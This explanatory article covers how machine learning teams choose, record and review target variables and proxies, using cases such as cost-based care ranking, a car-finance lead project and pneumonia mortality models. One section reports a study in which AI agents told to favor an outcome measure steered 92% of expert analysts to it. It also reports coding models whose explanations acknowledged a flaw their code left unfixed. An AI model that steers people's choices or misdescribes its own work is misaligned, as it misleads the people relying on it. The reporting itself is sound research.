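# Recording and auditing the choice of target variable before a model is trained

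## What a target variable is and why its choice comes first

A hospital wants to find the patients who most need extra care and offer them places in a care program. It has no measure of need in its files, but it has years of billing data, so its analysts train a model to predict how much each patient will cost next year.

The target variable of a machine learning model is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, in this case next year's cost. (In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a score called the reward, the reward plays the same role.) But the hospital cares about health need. Social scientists call this a construct, which people can define and argue about but the data do not record directly. Cost is a proxy, a measurable quantity used as the target variable in place of the construct. A label is the value of the target variable for one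 case, such as the $6,200 that one patient's care cost last year.

Problem formulation means turning a broad goal into a prediction task. It includes choosing the target variable, which patients to cover, and how to use the predictions. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) use "prediction task" for the narrower step of predicting a target variable from known facts about a case, and "problem formulation" for everything that connects this task to the goal.

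Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe tools, widely used by hospitals and insurers, that rank patients for care programs by predicted cost. They point out that much health care data exists to support insurance billing, so they do not attribute the choice to naivety. Other fields make similar substitutions. An employer who wants "good" salespeople may predict sales figures instead (Passi and Barocas, 2019, *Problem Formulation and Fairness*). *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses school districts that infer teachers' effectiveness from changes in their students' test scores, and COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts that counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

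### Notation

A few symbols keep the construct and its stand-in apart.

- Y* is the construct: health need.
- U is the set of recorded outcomes from which analysts could build a target, such as bills, emergency visits and diagnoses.
- Y = g(U) is the proxy. The rule g may pick out a single column (total cost) or combine several (one point per chronic condition, two per emergency visit).
- X is the set of features, the facts the hospital has about a patient when it makes the prediction: age, past diagnoses, past bills.
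- f(X) is the model's prediction of Y.

The hospital then acts on f(X), for instance by offering a place to every patient whose predicted cost is above some threshold.

Even Y* involves a choice. The purpose of a care program is to benefit patients. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the hospital, in choosing its target, assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most and that the patients with the greatest costs have the greatest needs. Someone could accept either assumption and reject the other.

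### How training and testing work

In supervised training, a model learns from examples that come with answers. The analysts take, say, 50,000 past patients and pair each one's features X with a label Y, the cost over the following year. The model f is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The training software computes f(X) for a batch of patients and measures the gap between predictions and labels with a second formula, the loss (often the squared difference). It then shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times. After training, the analysts can enter a current patient's features and get a prediction for the coming year.

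A model can score well on its training examples by fitting quirks that don't occur in other cases. To guard against this, the analysts set aside perhaps a fifth of the past patients before training begins. These cases, called the holdout data, are not used in training. Afterward the analysts run f on them and compare its predictions with the recorded costs. If the errors are about as small as they were on the training cases, the model has picked up a pattern that also holds for new patients, at least those of the same kind. Most published accuracy figures come from a comparison like this one.

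But the holdout labels come from the same rule g as the training labels. If cost and need were on the same scale, the error that matters to the hospital would split in two:

f(X) − Y* = [f(X) − Y] + [Y − Y*]

The first bracket is the model's error in predicting cost. The holdout data contain Y, so the analysts can compute this error for each patient and can shrink it with more data or a better model. The second bracket is the gap between cost and need, which depends only on g. The analysts cannot test g on their data the way they test f, because no row contains Y*. Passi and Barocas point out that when labels are wrong in both the training and test data, nobody can tell from the test when the model is making mistakes.

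The choice of target therefore comes first in importance as well as in time. Loss, accuracy, the comparison between rival models and the threshold for a place in the program are all defined in terms of Y, and improving any of them does not change g. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), the usual practice is to pick one reasonable proxy and evaluate the model as though that proxy were Y*, which makes the result depend heavily on which proxy is picked.

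The asymmetry is only partial. U usually contains outcomes that g leaves out, and analysts can check the proxy against those. A hospital could also pay physicians to examine a few hundred patients and rate their need. These ratings would probably measure need better than the proxy does, though they could still differ from patients' actual need.

Jacobs and Wallach think people lose sight of the difference between Y and Y* because measurement theory, which is basic to the social sciences, is largely missing from computer science. Mussgnug, in *AI Operationalism*, thinks this is only part of the explanation. His main case is a well-known 2015 article on "predicting poverty" from mobile phone records in Rwanda. Its researchers asked about 900 phone subscribers a short set of questions about their possessions, condensed the answers into an index, and trained a model to predict it. That index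 was itself a stand-in for the wealth index of a large household survey. The district averages matched the survey closely, with a correlation of 0.916, which supports the model as a predictor of the survey's index. But Mussgnug finds almost nothing in the article or its supplement on whether the index captures the kind of poverty a Rwandan policymaker needs to know about. In his view, the loose wording is useful to researchers because predicting "poverty" sounds relevant to policy, whereas they would have to show why predicting an asset index is relevant. If he is right, teaching engineers measurement theory will not be enough, since some of them have a reason to leave the gap unmentioned.

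### The kinds of validity

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to represent. Nobody can compute it from Y*, so reviewers gather evidence from several partial checks. The table lists the six most useful here, with cost as the proxy for health need.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Patients with kidney failure cost more than healthy ones, so cost passes. |
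| Content | Does the proxy cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Cost reflects access to care as well as illness, so it takes in something other than need. |
| Convergent | Does the proxy agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | Patients with high costs should also rank high when nurses rate their need. |
| Discriminant | Does the proxy stay clear of other constructs? | Among equally sick patients, cost should not rise with the quality of their insurance. |
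| Predictive | Does the proxy predict other things that go with the construct? | Patients with high costs should have worse results on blood tests that played no part in computing cost. |
| Consequential | What happens to people when someone acts on the measure? | If places go to costly patients, people who struggle to reach a doctor may miss out. |

Jacobs and Wallach, who proposed this scheme, include a seventh type, hypothesis validity, meaning that the measurements support what researchers already believe about the construct. They concede that it overlaps with predictive validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the scheme outside fairness research, to language models that grade other models' output.

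These checks differ in what they can establish. Face validity can only count against a measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares it to a statistical hypothesis test, in which an analyst learns something from a failure but very little from a pass. Cost would pass a face validity check at any hospital, which is one reason it is tempting as a target variable.

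A test of convergent validity is only as good as the measure used for comparison. Two reoffending scores that both rely on arrests will agree with each other, but both miss crimes that lead to no arrest. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security. A hospital that checked cost against the number of billed procedures would make the same mistake.

Predictive validity is the extent to which measurements of a proxy predict something other than the proxy itself. Despite the name, a holdout test does little to establish it, because that test shows how well the model f predicts the target Y. Cost lacked predictive validity as a proxy for health in a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health.

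*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* offers a formal setup for discriminant validity. Alongside the reasonable proxies, the analyst names an "impermissible" one, such as race or an outcome other than the intended one. The concern is that a model may predict this impermissible proxy very well. An advantage of this setup is that it doesn't require access to the intended outcome, Y*.

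Consequential validity differs from the other kinds of validity because it concerns effects on people more than the meaning of a number. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) traces it to Samuel Messick, who argued in 1987 that the consequences of a measuring instrument are part of its validity. On this view, a hospital also has to consider unintended effects, including the effects of how it defined need and whom it consulted.

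Validity can't be reduced to a single score. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree, which is sensible but makes it harder to enforce within a project than accuracy. When Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care, they found hard cutoffs for accuracy and flexible standards for validity. One interviewee continued a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7 (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it). Guerdan and colleagues suspect that data scientists are stricter about accuracy because they can express it as one number.

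### Earlier recognition of the problem

Statisticians recognized this problem long before machine learning was an industry. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, called it an error of the third kind, which Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, explained as "giving the right answer to the wrong question". Hand complained that statisticians choose tractable methods before they have worked out what the client wants to know. He considered turning the client's problem into a statistical question one of the hardest steps in any analysis, and held client and statistician jointly responsible for it.

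Hand illustrates the problem with proxies by describing two researchers who compare the fuel efficiency of two types of car, using two cars of each type. The type 1 cars run 1 and 4 miles per gallon, and the type 2 cars both run 2. An English researcher averages these figures, gets 2.5 for type 1 and 2.0 for type 2, and prefers type 1. A French researcher measures gallons per mile instead, gets averages of 0.625 for type 1 and 0.5 for type 2, and prefers type 2 because it uses less fuel. Both calculations are correct. The average of a set of reciprocals is not the reciprocal of the average, so the two proxies can disagree about groups even though they rank any two individual cars identically. Hand suggests that most drivers want to know how much fuel a given journey will take, which favors the French measure, but the choice depends on the purpose and can't be made from the data. Similarly,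 two candidate targets for a hospital may seem interchangeable for individual patients and still lead to different decisions. Hand has continued to write about the subject, most recently in the book *What's the Question?* (2026).

CRISP-DM, the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, is a guide that divides a project into phases. The first phase, "business understanding", includes converting the business's objectives into a data mining problem. According to Passi and Barocas, CRISP-DM is the most widely adopted guide of its type, but it leaves this conversion almost entirely unexplained. Practitioners came to call this part of the job an art. A team could follow CRISP-DM faithfully and still have no procedure for telling a good target from a bad one.

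The legal stakes became clear with Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, who examined data mining under Title VII, the US law against discrimination in employment. They argued that discrimination by a model is nearly always unintentional, and for that reason hard to trace or to explain to a court. One place it gets in is the target variable. In their written testimony (2015) to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, they explained that "good employee" has many defensible definitions, and that each may weigh more or less heavily on protected groups. An employer who wants to avoid the harm has to predict it at the outset, when choosing among them. They also thought that an employer could be liable for careless problem specification, if the trait it predicts has too little to do with the job. (When their testimony warns about "proxies", it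 means features in X that reveal membership in a protected group, such as distance from home to work, and not stand-ins for a construct.)

Both ideas appear in a set of lecture slides, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), which lists "construct validity" and "Type III error" one under the other as notes on specifying a target variable.

### Recording, reviewing and stopping

An organization can take several measures to address the problem, and it helps to keep them separate because many organizations take one and assume they have taken the others.

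A team can record its choice of target variable in a target record, a dated account of what the model will be trained to predict, which alternatives the team considered and why it chose this one. A hospital's record might state that its analysts considered emergency visits and counts of chronic conditions, but chose cost because every patient has a figure for it. The record doesn't make cost a better proxy, but it gives a physician a specific decision to object to and lets an investigator five years later tell whether the team considered a risk or overlooked it.

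The team can arrange a target review, in which people who did not choose the target examine the choice and can bring in evidence that the team lacked or preferred not to look for. These reviewers have little software to help them at this stage. Guerdan and colleagues know of only two systems designed to support the construction of a target variable, and most toolkits for checking models are designed for a target that is already fixed.

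An organization can also give a reviewer the authority to reject a target variable. Without that authority, the reviewer can only give advice, which a team with a deadline can ignore. Researchers at Meta built a tool for checking proxy outcomes, and *proxymate* (2026) reports two applications in which every candidate proxy failed. In one, the rejection sent the developers back to build a proxy that combined several measures. In the other, it kept a personalization model trained on biased outcomes out of use. If the company had rejected those outcomes before training, it would also have avoided training the model.

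## How teams settle on a proxy

Teams usually choose a target variable in stages. They start from a loose goal, find that the data for it are missing or poor, and rework the target until a model can predict it. Passi and Barocas, one of whom worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company, give the most detailed account of this process.

### A car-finance project

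A subsidiary of that company, which Passi and Barocas call CarCorp, collects the details of people who want to finance a car but have low credit scores (300 to 600) or short credit histories. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

The staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers have different approval rules, so one dealer may approve a person whom another turns down. The first target was therefore whether a particular dealer would finance a particular person. With good predictions, CarCorp could send each lead to the dealer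 most likely to approve the financing.

But labels for this target barely existed. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads that year, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, and they had little incentive to do so. The data scientists said that matching was impossible without this information and urged the company to start collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they had.

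The CarCorp team settled on credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, so it had only approximate ranges from business partners, and only for about 10% of its leads. The new plan was to train a model on those leads and predict the score ranges for the rest.

The ranges overlapped, however. One partner might use 476–525 where another used 451–500 and 501–550, so the ranges could not serve as labels without being reconciled. While a data scientist was working on this, the business analysts suggested a shortcut. Market research and some word of mouth indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so the target became whether a person's score was above 500.

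This made most of the reconciling unnecessary, but a person in the 476–525 range could still be above or below the cutoff, and CarCorp most needed to get those borderline cases right. The best models did slightly better than chance. Free tax statistics by zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but decided against it because they couldn't tell whether the data would be useful without paying for them. Two months later, with no progress, the project came to a halt.

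Passi and Barocas describe the result as a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for financeability, which stood in for quality. Each substitution had a sensible reason, but the errors can add up. A score above 500 does not guarantee that a given dealer will approve the loan, and an approved loan does not help a dealer who doesn't stock the car.

The choice of target also affected who might reach a dealer: almost everyone would have had some chance if the model predicted dealer decisions, but people below 500 might never have heard from a dealer under the cutoff. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that dealer decisions were the fairer target, because a model trained on them would cater to dealers' existing biases, whereas the cutoff might have sent dealers people of a kind they had not financed before. The staff did not explicitly debate these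 differences.

The project stopped because the model was inaccurate. Nobody had shown that the cutoff was a bad measure of lead quality, and if the model had been accurate, CarCorp might have used it without finding out. One business analyst later blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, since people have bad credit for many reasons, from divorce to gambling. By then he was judging the project by its latest target, and his explanation left out the original question of which leads bring dealers business.

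### What data scientists balance

The interviews by Guerdan and colleagues cover more projects in less depth. Each of the fifteen data scientists described a past project and then worked through an invented one. Those in health care, for instance, had to choose a target for an emergency room model from five outcomes, including hospital admission and death. The researchers found that data scientists weigh validity against four other criteria.

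| Criterion | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the target capture the construct? | A stay of 12 hours in an emergency department may reflect short staffing more than illness. |
| Predictive performance | Can a model predict it accurately enough? | One data scientist changed the outcome in a diabetes project because the original was hard to predict. |
| Simplicity | Can the team explain and maintain it? | An essay-scoring company gave up a target with several outcomes because it made the code unreliable. |
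| Resource requirements | What would it take to collect and maintain the data? | A math tutoring company avoided extra tests because they take up pupils' school time. |
| Portability | Will it work in other places? | An animal health project used coarse health information so that its model could work across clinics. |

A team may have good reason to give up some validity for one of the other four criteria. Extra testing takes time away from lessons, and a target that breaks the software helps nobody. But validity is the easiest of the five to relax without anyone noticing. Guerdan and colleagues saw signs in several projects of what they call standard erosion, in which a team lowers its standard for validity over successive versions of the target to gain accuracy or simplicity.

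### Five ways to rework a target

When a target fails on one of these criteria, data scientists change it. Guerdan and colleagues identify five strategies.

Piggybacking means reusing a choice from an earlier project. A data scientist working on university admissions proposed to predict whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. This saves time and makes results comparable, but it can also carry over a flaw. The essay-scoring company, whose scale ran from 1 to 6, had this problem with an evaluation measure. It tuned its model to the most prominent measure of agreement in its field, and the model then almost never awarded a 6. Some students rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times trying to get one, and the company switched to a measure that made perfect scores attainable. A borrowed target variable can go wrong in the same way.

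Composing combines several outcomes into one target. One data scientist wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students and reasoned that test scores show what a student knows, so grades below the level that those scores predict suggest a lack of effort:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores

While teaching an introductory class, this data scientist noticed that students with low values were more willing to copy homework. The values also matched later records of who stayed in college and graduated. That is evidence for the formula, but the difference in it also includes the effects of everything else that lowers grades, such as illness, a night job or a strict teacher. Students with those problems may also be more likely to drop out, so the graduation records can't be used to tell them apart from students who make little effort.

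Composite targets can also be hard to defend. Another data scientist built a measure of student engagement from several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. A single outcome that they regarded as "hard data" was easier to justify, even though the data scientist thought it was less valid.

Swapping replaces one outcome with another, as CarCorp did. In the diabetes project, a data scientist set out to predict complications, with a heart condition as the target. The condition was hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the biological measurements available as features. It was so closely related that the model may not have been making a real prediction. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have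 been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

Teams use bridging when a good measure exists but is scarce. The math tutoring company wanted to know whether rewritten content helped weak readers, but it had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. Its data scientist trained a neural network to predict those scores from how students worked through an early lesson in the software. The predictions agreed reasonably well with the scores the company had, so it used the predictions to identify weak readers at other schools and found that the new content helped these students a good deal. The company could check the predictions only at schools that shared their scores, and other schools might differ.

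Refining adjusts the definition of a target without replacing it. In one project, veterinarians could recognize a diabetic dog but struggled to state rules that a computer could apply to its records. A data scientist drafted rules and went through clinical notes with a vet to find animals the rules had misclassified. They then added conditions to fix these errors, such as one on white blood cell count. They repeated this 20 to 30 times and accepted that about 10% of cases would still be wrong.

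A reviewer has more reason to worry about the diabetes swap than about the vet's corrections. The corrections brought the labels closer to the disease. The team made the swap because accuracy was poor, and an outcome that is easier to predict is not necessarily a better measure of what the team cares about.

### The celiac project

One of the fifteen data scientists abandoned a project because of a flaw none of these strategies could repair. The model was meant to flag patients at a general clinic who were at risk of celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. An early version predicted test results with good accuracy. Then the data scientist realized that physicians had tested only patients who already looked sick. The model had learned to distinguish celiac disease from other conditions among people who seemed ill, but the clinic would use it on every patient. Holdout data could not reveal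 the problem, because the holdout patients had also looked sick enough to test.

The test result was a reasonable target for the patients who had one. The fault was in the population, which is also part of problem formulation. Guerdan and colleagues credit the discovery of this fault to the data scientist's attention to method and personal interest in biostatistics. The project had momentum and strong support from its stakeholders, but the team considered several workarounds and rejected them all. The data scientist came across case-control methods only after the project had ended. Guerdan and colleagues consider these biostatistical techniques tailor-made for the problem. A record of exactly why the project stopped would let the clinic resume it.

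### The pull of predictable targets

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how much a display of accuracy influences the choice of a target, which interviews can't show. They ran a controlled experiment with 48 science and technology students, all of whom had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning.

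Each participant did two tasks. One was to find students whose grades were falling. In the other, they played a data scientist at a university who wanted to find students with mental health problems during the COVID-19 pandemic and offer them therapy. For this task, they chose from ten yes-or-no outcomes from a student survey, which ranged from clearly relevant ones, such as frequent worry about one's mental health, to barely relevant ones, such as frequent hand washing or shopping for groceries online. Participants could use one outcome as the target or join two with "or", which gave 10 + 45 = 55 candidate proxies.

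For any candidate, the software could quickly train a simple model and report its sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the model catches. It also calculated a relevance score by using a language model to compare the wording of the candidate with the wording of the goal. What participants saw depended on which of four interfaces they had:

- Baseline: participants put candidates together themselves and saw the sensitivity of each.
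- Performance First: a list ranked all the candidates by sensitivity.
- Relevance First: a list ranked them by relevance score, and participants could click on a candidate to see its sensitivity.
- Pareto Front: the list showed both numbers and put at the top the candidates that no other candidate beat on both.

Each participant used two of the four, and 24 people used each one. Participants were told to consider both relevance and sensitivity but could decide how to weigh them.

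People who saw no relevance score chose proxies that were less relevant and generally easier to predict. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.8 counts as large.

| Comparison | Loss of relevance (g) | Gain in sensitivity (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline vs. Relevance First | 1.14 | not reported |
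| Baseline vs. Pareto Front | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Performance First vs. Relevance First | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| Performance First vs. Pareto Front | 1.34 | 1.13 |

The Baseline results are the most surprising, since that interface recommended nothing. On average, its users started with relevant candidates and drifted toward ones with higher sensitivity. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias. They suggest that people pursue sensitivity because comparing two numbers takes less thought than judging relevance. The participants seemed unaware of the effect, because they rated their final choices as moderately relevant whichever interface they had used. One Performance First user described noticing that some candidates had higher sensitivity and then thinking of reasons they might be relevant after all. *Who Leads?*, an earlier 20-participant study from the same group, also found that recommending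 proxies by accuracy sped up decisions but biased people toward misaligned ones.

The researchers deliberately picked outcomes for which relevance and sensitivity conflicted, so the experiment shows how people respond to such a conflict but not how often real projects face one. The conflict already existed in the mental health data. For the grades task, the researchers created it by relabeling the same data so that the most relevant names went with the least predictable columns. The participants were also students, and experts may have a firmer idea of what makes a useful model.

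The relevance score is a weaker point of the study because two of the interfaces displayed it and the researchers then used it to grade everyone's choices, which favors the people who had seen it. When they rebuilt the scores from participants' own judgments of which candidates were more relevant, the pattern held but was weaker. Performance First still did worse than Relevance First (g = 0.78) and Pareto Front (g = 0.84), but the gap between Baseline and Pareto Front was less certain (p = 0.066). The evidence is stronger for people who see a list ranked by accuracy than for people who explore on their own.

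A score based on wording would also miss many bad proxies. "Cost of care" and "need for care" are similar phrases, but cost also depends on who gets to see a doctor. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that text similarity can miss such causal relationships.

### AI assistants and the choice of target

Data scientists increasingly hand parts of this work to AI systems. According to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents can run many plausible analyses with few resources, which makes it easier to pick a convenient one and harder for others to detect that choice.

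An AI assistant may also choose the target if its user doesn't specify one. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk models in child welfare, health care and job training. In the child welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child, so they need to know the risk if they do nothing. The data record whether someone reported the child again within six months. But an investigation may have led to help for the family that prevented a second report, and a model trained on all the records will make such children look safe.

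The workers need E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without an investigation for a child with features X. A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under the workers' past decisions. One remedy is to train only on children who were not investigated. This works if the features capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if some children with similar features were not investigated.

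When the prompt gave no hint of the problem, the six models tested in August 2026 never dealt with it in the child welfare or health care tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of their child welfare responses and 2% of their health care responses. Both groups did better on the job training task (20% and 78%), perhaps because those data are well known from research on this problem. When the prompt plainly described how decisions affect outcomes and how people would use the predictions, the newer models produced suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses.

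Reading an assistant's explanation is not a sufficient check. In 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses without a hint, the text acknowledged the problem but the code did not solve it, though most of these responses warned the user about this. People may also accept an assistant's suggestion too readily. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly assigned each AI agent an outcome measure to favor, and 92% of the expert analysts working with the agents chose the measure their agent had been told to favor.

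### Keeping a record of a moving target

A form filled in at the start of CarCorp's project would have named dealer decisions as the target, but by the time the data scientists were training models, they were predicting whether a credit score was above 500. A reviewer who relied on the form would have examined the dropped target and missed the one that might have reached customers. A target record therefore needs a new dated entry whenever the target changes, which a version-controlled file makes easy. Each entry should give the reason for the change, so that reviewers can look most closely at changes made to improve accuracy. The original goal should stay at the top of the record, since CarCorp's analyst seems to have lost sight of it within months. If an AI assistant wrote the code, someone also has to check that the code estimates the target named in the latest entry.

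A stricter approach is to fix the target in advance. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman et al., 2023) adapts a practice from psychology and medicine in which researchers declare their analysis plan before carrying it out. This discourages them from changing the plan to suit the results and lets readers compare the plan with what they did.

Guerdan and colleagues object that a fixed plan would rule out the improvisation that data scientists depend on when their data are limited. Their best example is the measure of reading ability, which the data scientist at the tutoring company thought of after coming across a colleague's work by chance. The data scientist said that with unlimited data, the team would have collected test scores from everyone. The work ethic measure also drew on experience in the classroom. A plan written on the first day would probably not have included either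 measure.

These stories are weaker evidence for improvisation than they seem. The data scientists were describing their own successes, many were highly experienced, and the researchers recruited them through professional networks. Nobody compared their measures with ones that a planned project would have produced. More planning would probably have helped the celiac project. If the team had asked which patients had test results, and why, it could have found the flaw before building a model. Quick trials with throwaway models are still useful for learning whether a target can be predicted at all, as long as the team doesn't treat predictability as evidence that the target is a good one.

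As a compromise, Guerdan and colleagues propose that the team set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start but leave the target open. The team can then swap, combine and refine outcomes as it learns about the data, but it has to stop if no candidate meets every standard. Validity is the hardest criterion to set a standard for because no single score measures it. For essay scoring, they suggest a minimum level of agreement between the automated scores and those of human experts. CarCorp could have asked the few dealers who shared their decisions how often they had financed people on each side of the 500 line, and decided beforehand how large a difference would justify using that line.

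## Why a proxy can be predicted well and still be wrong

CarCorp gave up on its target because the models could barely predict it, but a badly chosen target can also be easy to predict. In a small invented example, a model predicts such a target without error.

### A perfect model of the wrong quantity

Suppose a hospital equates health need with a patient's number of chronic conditions. Patients in group A cost $2,000 a year per condition. Patients in group B have more trouble getting to a doctor, so they cost $1,500 a year per condition. The hospital trains a model to predict annual cost and offers a place in its care program to everyone whose predicted cost is at least $9,000. The model predicts every patient's cost exactly.

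| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, group A | Place? | Predicted cost, group B | Place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | No | $6,000 | No |
| 5 | $10,000 | Yes | $7,500 | No |
| 6 | $12,000 | Yes | $9,000 | Yes |

Patients in group A get a place once they have five conditions, while patients in group B need six. Yet the model's error on the holdout data is zero. The model is also calibrated for cost in both groups, which means that patients with a given prediction cost that amount on average. It is not calibrated for need, because a prediction of $6,000 goes to group A patients with three conditions and group B patients with four.

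To put this generally, let S be the score f(X), G the group and k the cost per condition in that group. Then:

E[Y | S = s, G = A] = E[Y | S = s, G = B] = s

E[Y* | S = s, G] = s / k

The first line can hold perfectly while the second gives a different result for each group. Here, group B patients have a third more conditions at every score. This is label choice bias, the unequal treatment that results when a proxy relates to the construct differently in different groups. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider it distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. The usual remedies for a biased model, such as collecting more data on the smaller group, would only bring the hospital's model closer to one that predicts cost perfectly, and that model would still have label choice bias.

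Fairness corrections have the same limitation if they work on the proxy. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, tried one on health care data by estimating the effect of race on cost and then making predictions as though all patients were of the same race. This only slightly reduced the racial gap in chronic conditions among patients with the same score. They had more success with a statistical model that treats cost, chronic conditions and other outcomes as imperfect signs of one unrecorded quantity, health. This assumes that the errors in these signs are unrelated once health is taken into account. Poor access to doctors could violate that assumption, because it both lowers bills and leaves conditions undiagnosed.

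### Five sources of target variable bias

Unequal costs are only one reason a label can mislead. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish five sources of what they call target variable bias, a systematic difference between the outcome people care about and the one in the data. Bail decisions can illustrate all five. A judge wants to know whether a defendant would commit a crime if released before trial, but the court's model predicts a new arrest.

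- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the construct and the proxy. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have committed no crime.
- Intervention effects occur when past decisions changed the outcomes in the data, as investigations may have done in the child welfare records. Court-ordered drug treatment could have the same effect on new arrests.
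- Selective labels occur when the data contain an outcome only for people who received a particular decision. Defendants who stayed in jail have no record of what they would have done outside.
- Selection bias occurs when the facts of a case influenced past decisions, so that the labeled data contain too many people of one kind and too few of another. If judges rarely released young men with long records, the model has few such men to learn from and may predict poorly for them.
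- Confounding bias occurs when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. Judges may release defendants whose families come to court and promise to help. The released defendants are then safer than jailed ones with identical files, and a model trained on them underestimates the risk of the others.

Measurement error can affect any model. The other four matter only when the decision can affect the outcome or whether anyone observes it. They do not affect a model that estimates the nutrients in a meal, because no decision about the meal changes what is in it, but they can affect tools that help to allocate loans, treatment or tutoring.

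When training records include people who have already been helped, those who benefit most from help can appear to need it less than others. Suppose one group of students has a 60% chance of failing a course without a tutor and a 20% chance with one, and a school has tutored three quarters of them. Their recorded failure rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. A second group fails 35% of the time with or without a tutor. A model trained on these records to predict failure would prioritize the second group for tutoring, even though tutoring doesn't lower their failure rate.

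The sources can also combine. The celiac project had both selective labels and selection bias, because only patients who looked sick had test results. Guerdan and colleagues point out that confounding also limits how well statistical methods can correct for intervention effects and selective labels.

The same researchers looked at 72 experiments in which people made decisions with the help of predictions. In 66 of them, the experimenters assumed that the proxy was the real target, that people and models had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

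### Outcomes that nobody could have recorded

Even when every label is correct, the target variable can be wrong for the decision it is meant to inform. In 1995 Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team building models to help physicians decide which pneumonia patients to hospitalize. He trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, and it achieved an AUC of 0.86. But another model that learned readable rules from the same data included a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Physicians said this was probably because they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home.

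Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses this case to describe target specification bias, the gap between what correct labels record and what decision makers want to know. There is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. But the physicians needed to know how likely each patient was to die if all of them received the same care, which is a counterfactual outcome.

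Tal distinguishes this bias from recording mistakes, such as entering a positive test as negative, and from tests that miss a disease. It also differs from using cost in place of illness, because death is the right kind of outcome, so choosing a different column doesn't solve the problem. More data from the same hospital would not reveal the bias, since the new patients with asthma would also have gone to intensive care. A different accuracy measure or a generic fairness criterion would not reveal it either.

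This overlaps with the intervention effects in *Ground(less) Truth*, but Tal also applies the idea to diagnosis. Models that screen for skin cancer learn from biopsy results. Black patients in the US are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so the data may contain too few of their early cancers, even if each biopsy is accurate. A physician wants to know what diagnosis a patient would receive if diagnosis were equally reliable for everyone.

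Caruana's model matched the recorded outcomes, but Tal argues that these labels were only a stand-in for what the physicians wanted to know. A model that matches its labels may have done what it was trained to do, but that doesn't make its predictions suitable for deciding whom to admit.

Tal's remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a cesium atom free of all disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. Metrologists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal. For example, they vary the density of the atoms and calculate what the clock's frequency would be at zero density. They include the remaining uncertainty in the clock's stated accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to report accuracy in a similar way, relative to the counterfactual outcome.

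This will be harder in medicine. Physicists agree on what an undisturbed atom is, but "the same care" could mean rest at home or a bed in intensive care, and the order of patients by risk may depend on which is meant. Tal accepts that choosing a counterfactual takes clinical judgment and that patients, physicians and insurers may disagree about it. A hospital can at least make the choice explicit, for example by defining the target as "risk of death within 30 days if sent home" rather than "risk of death".

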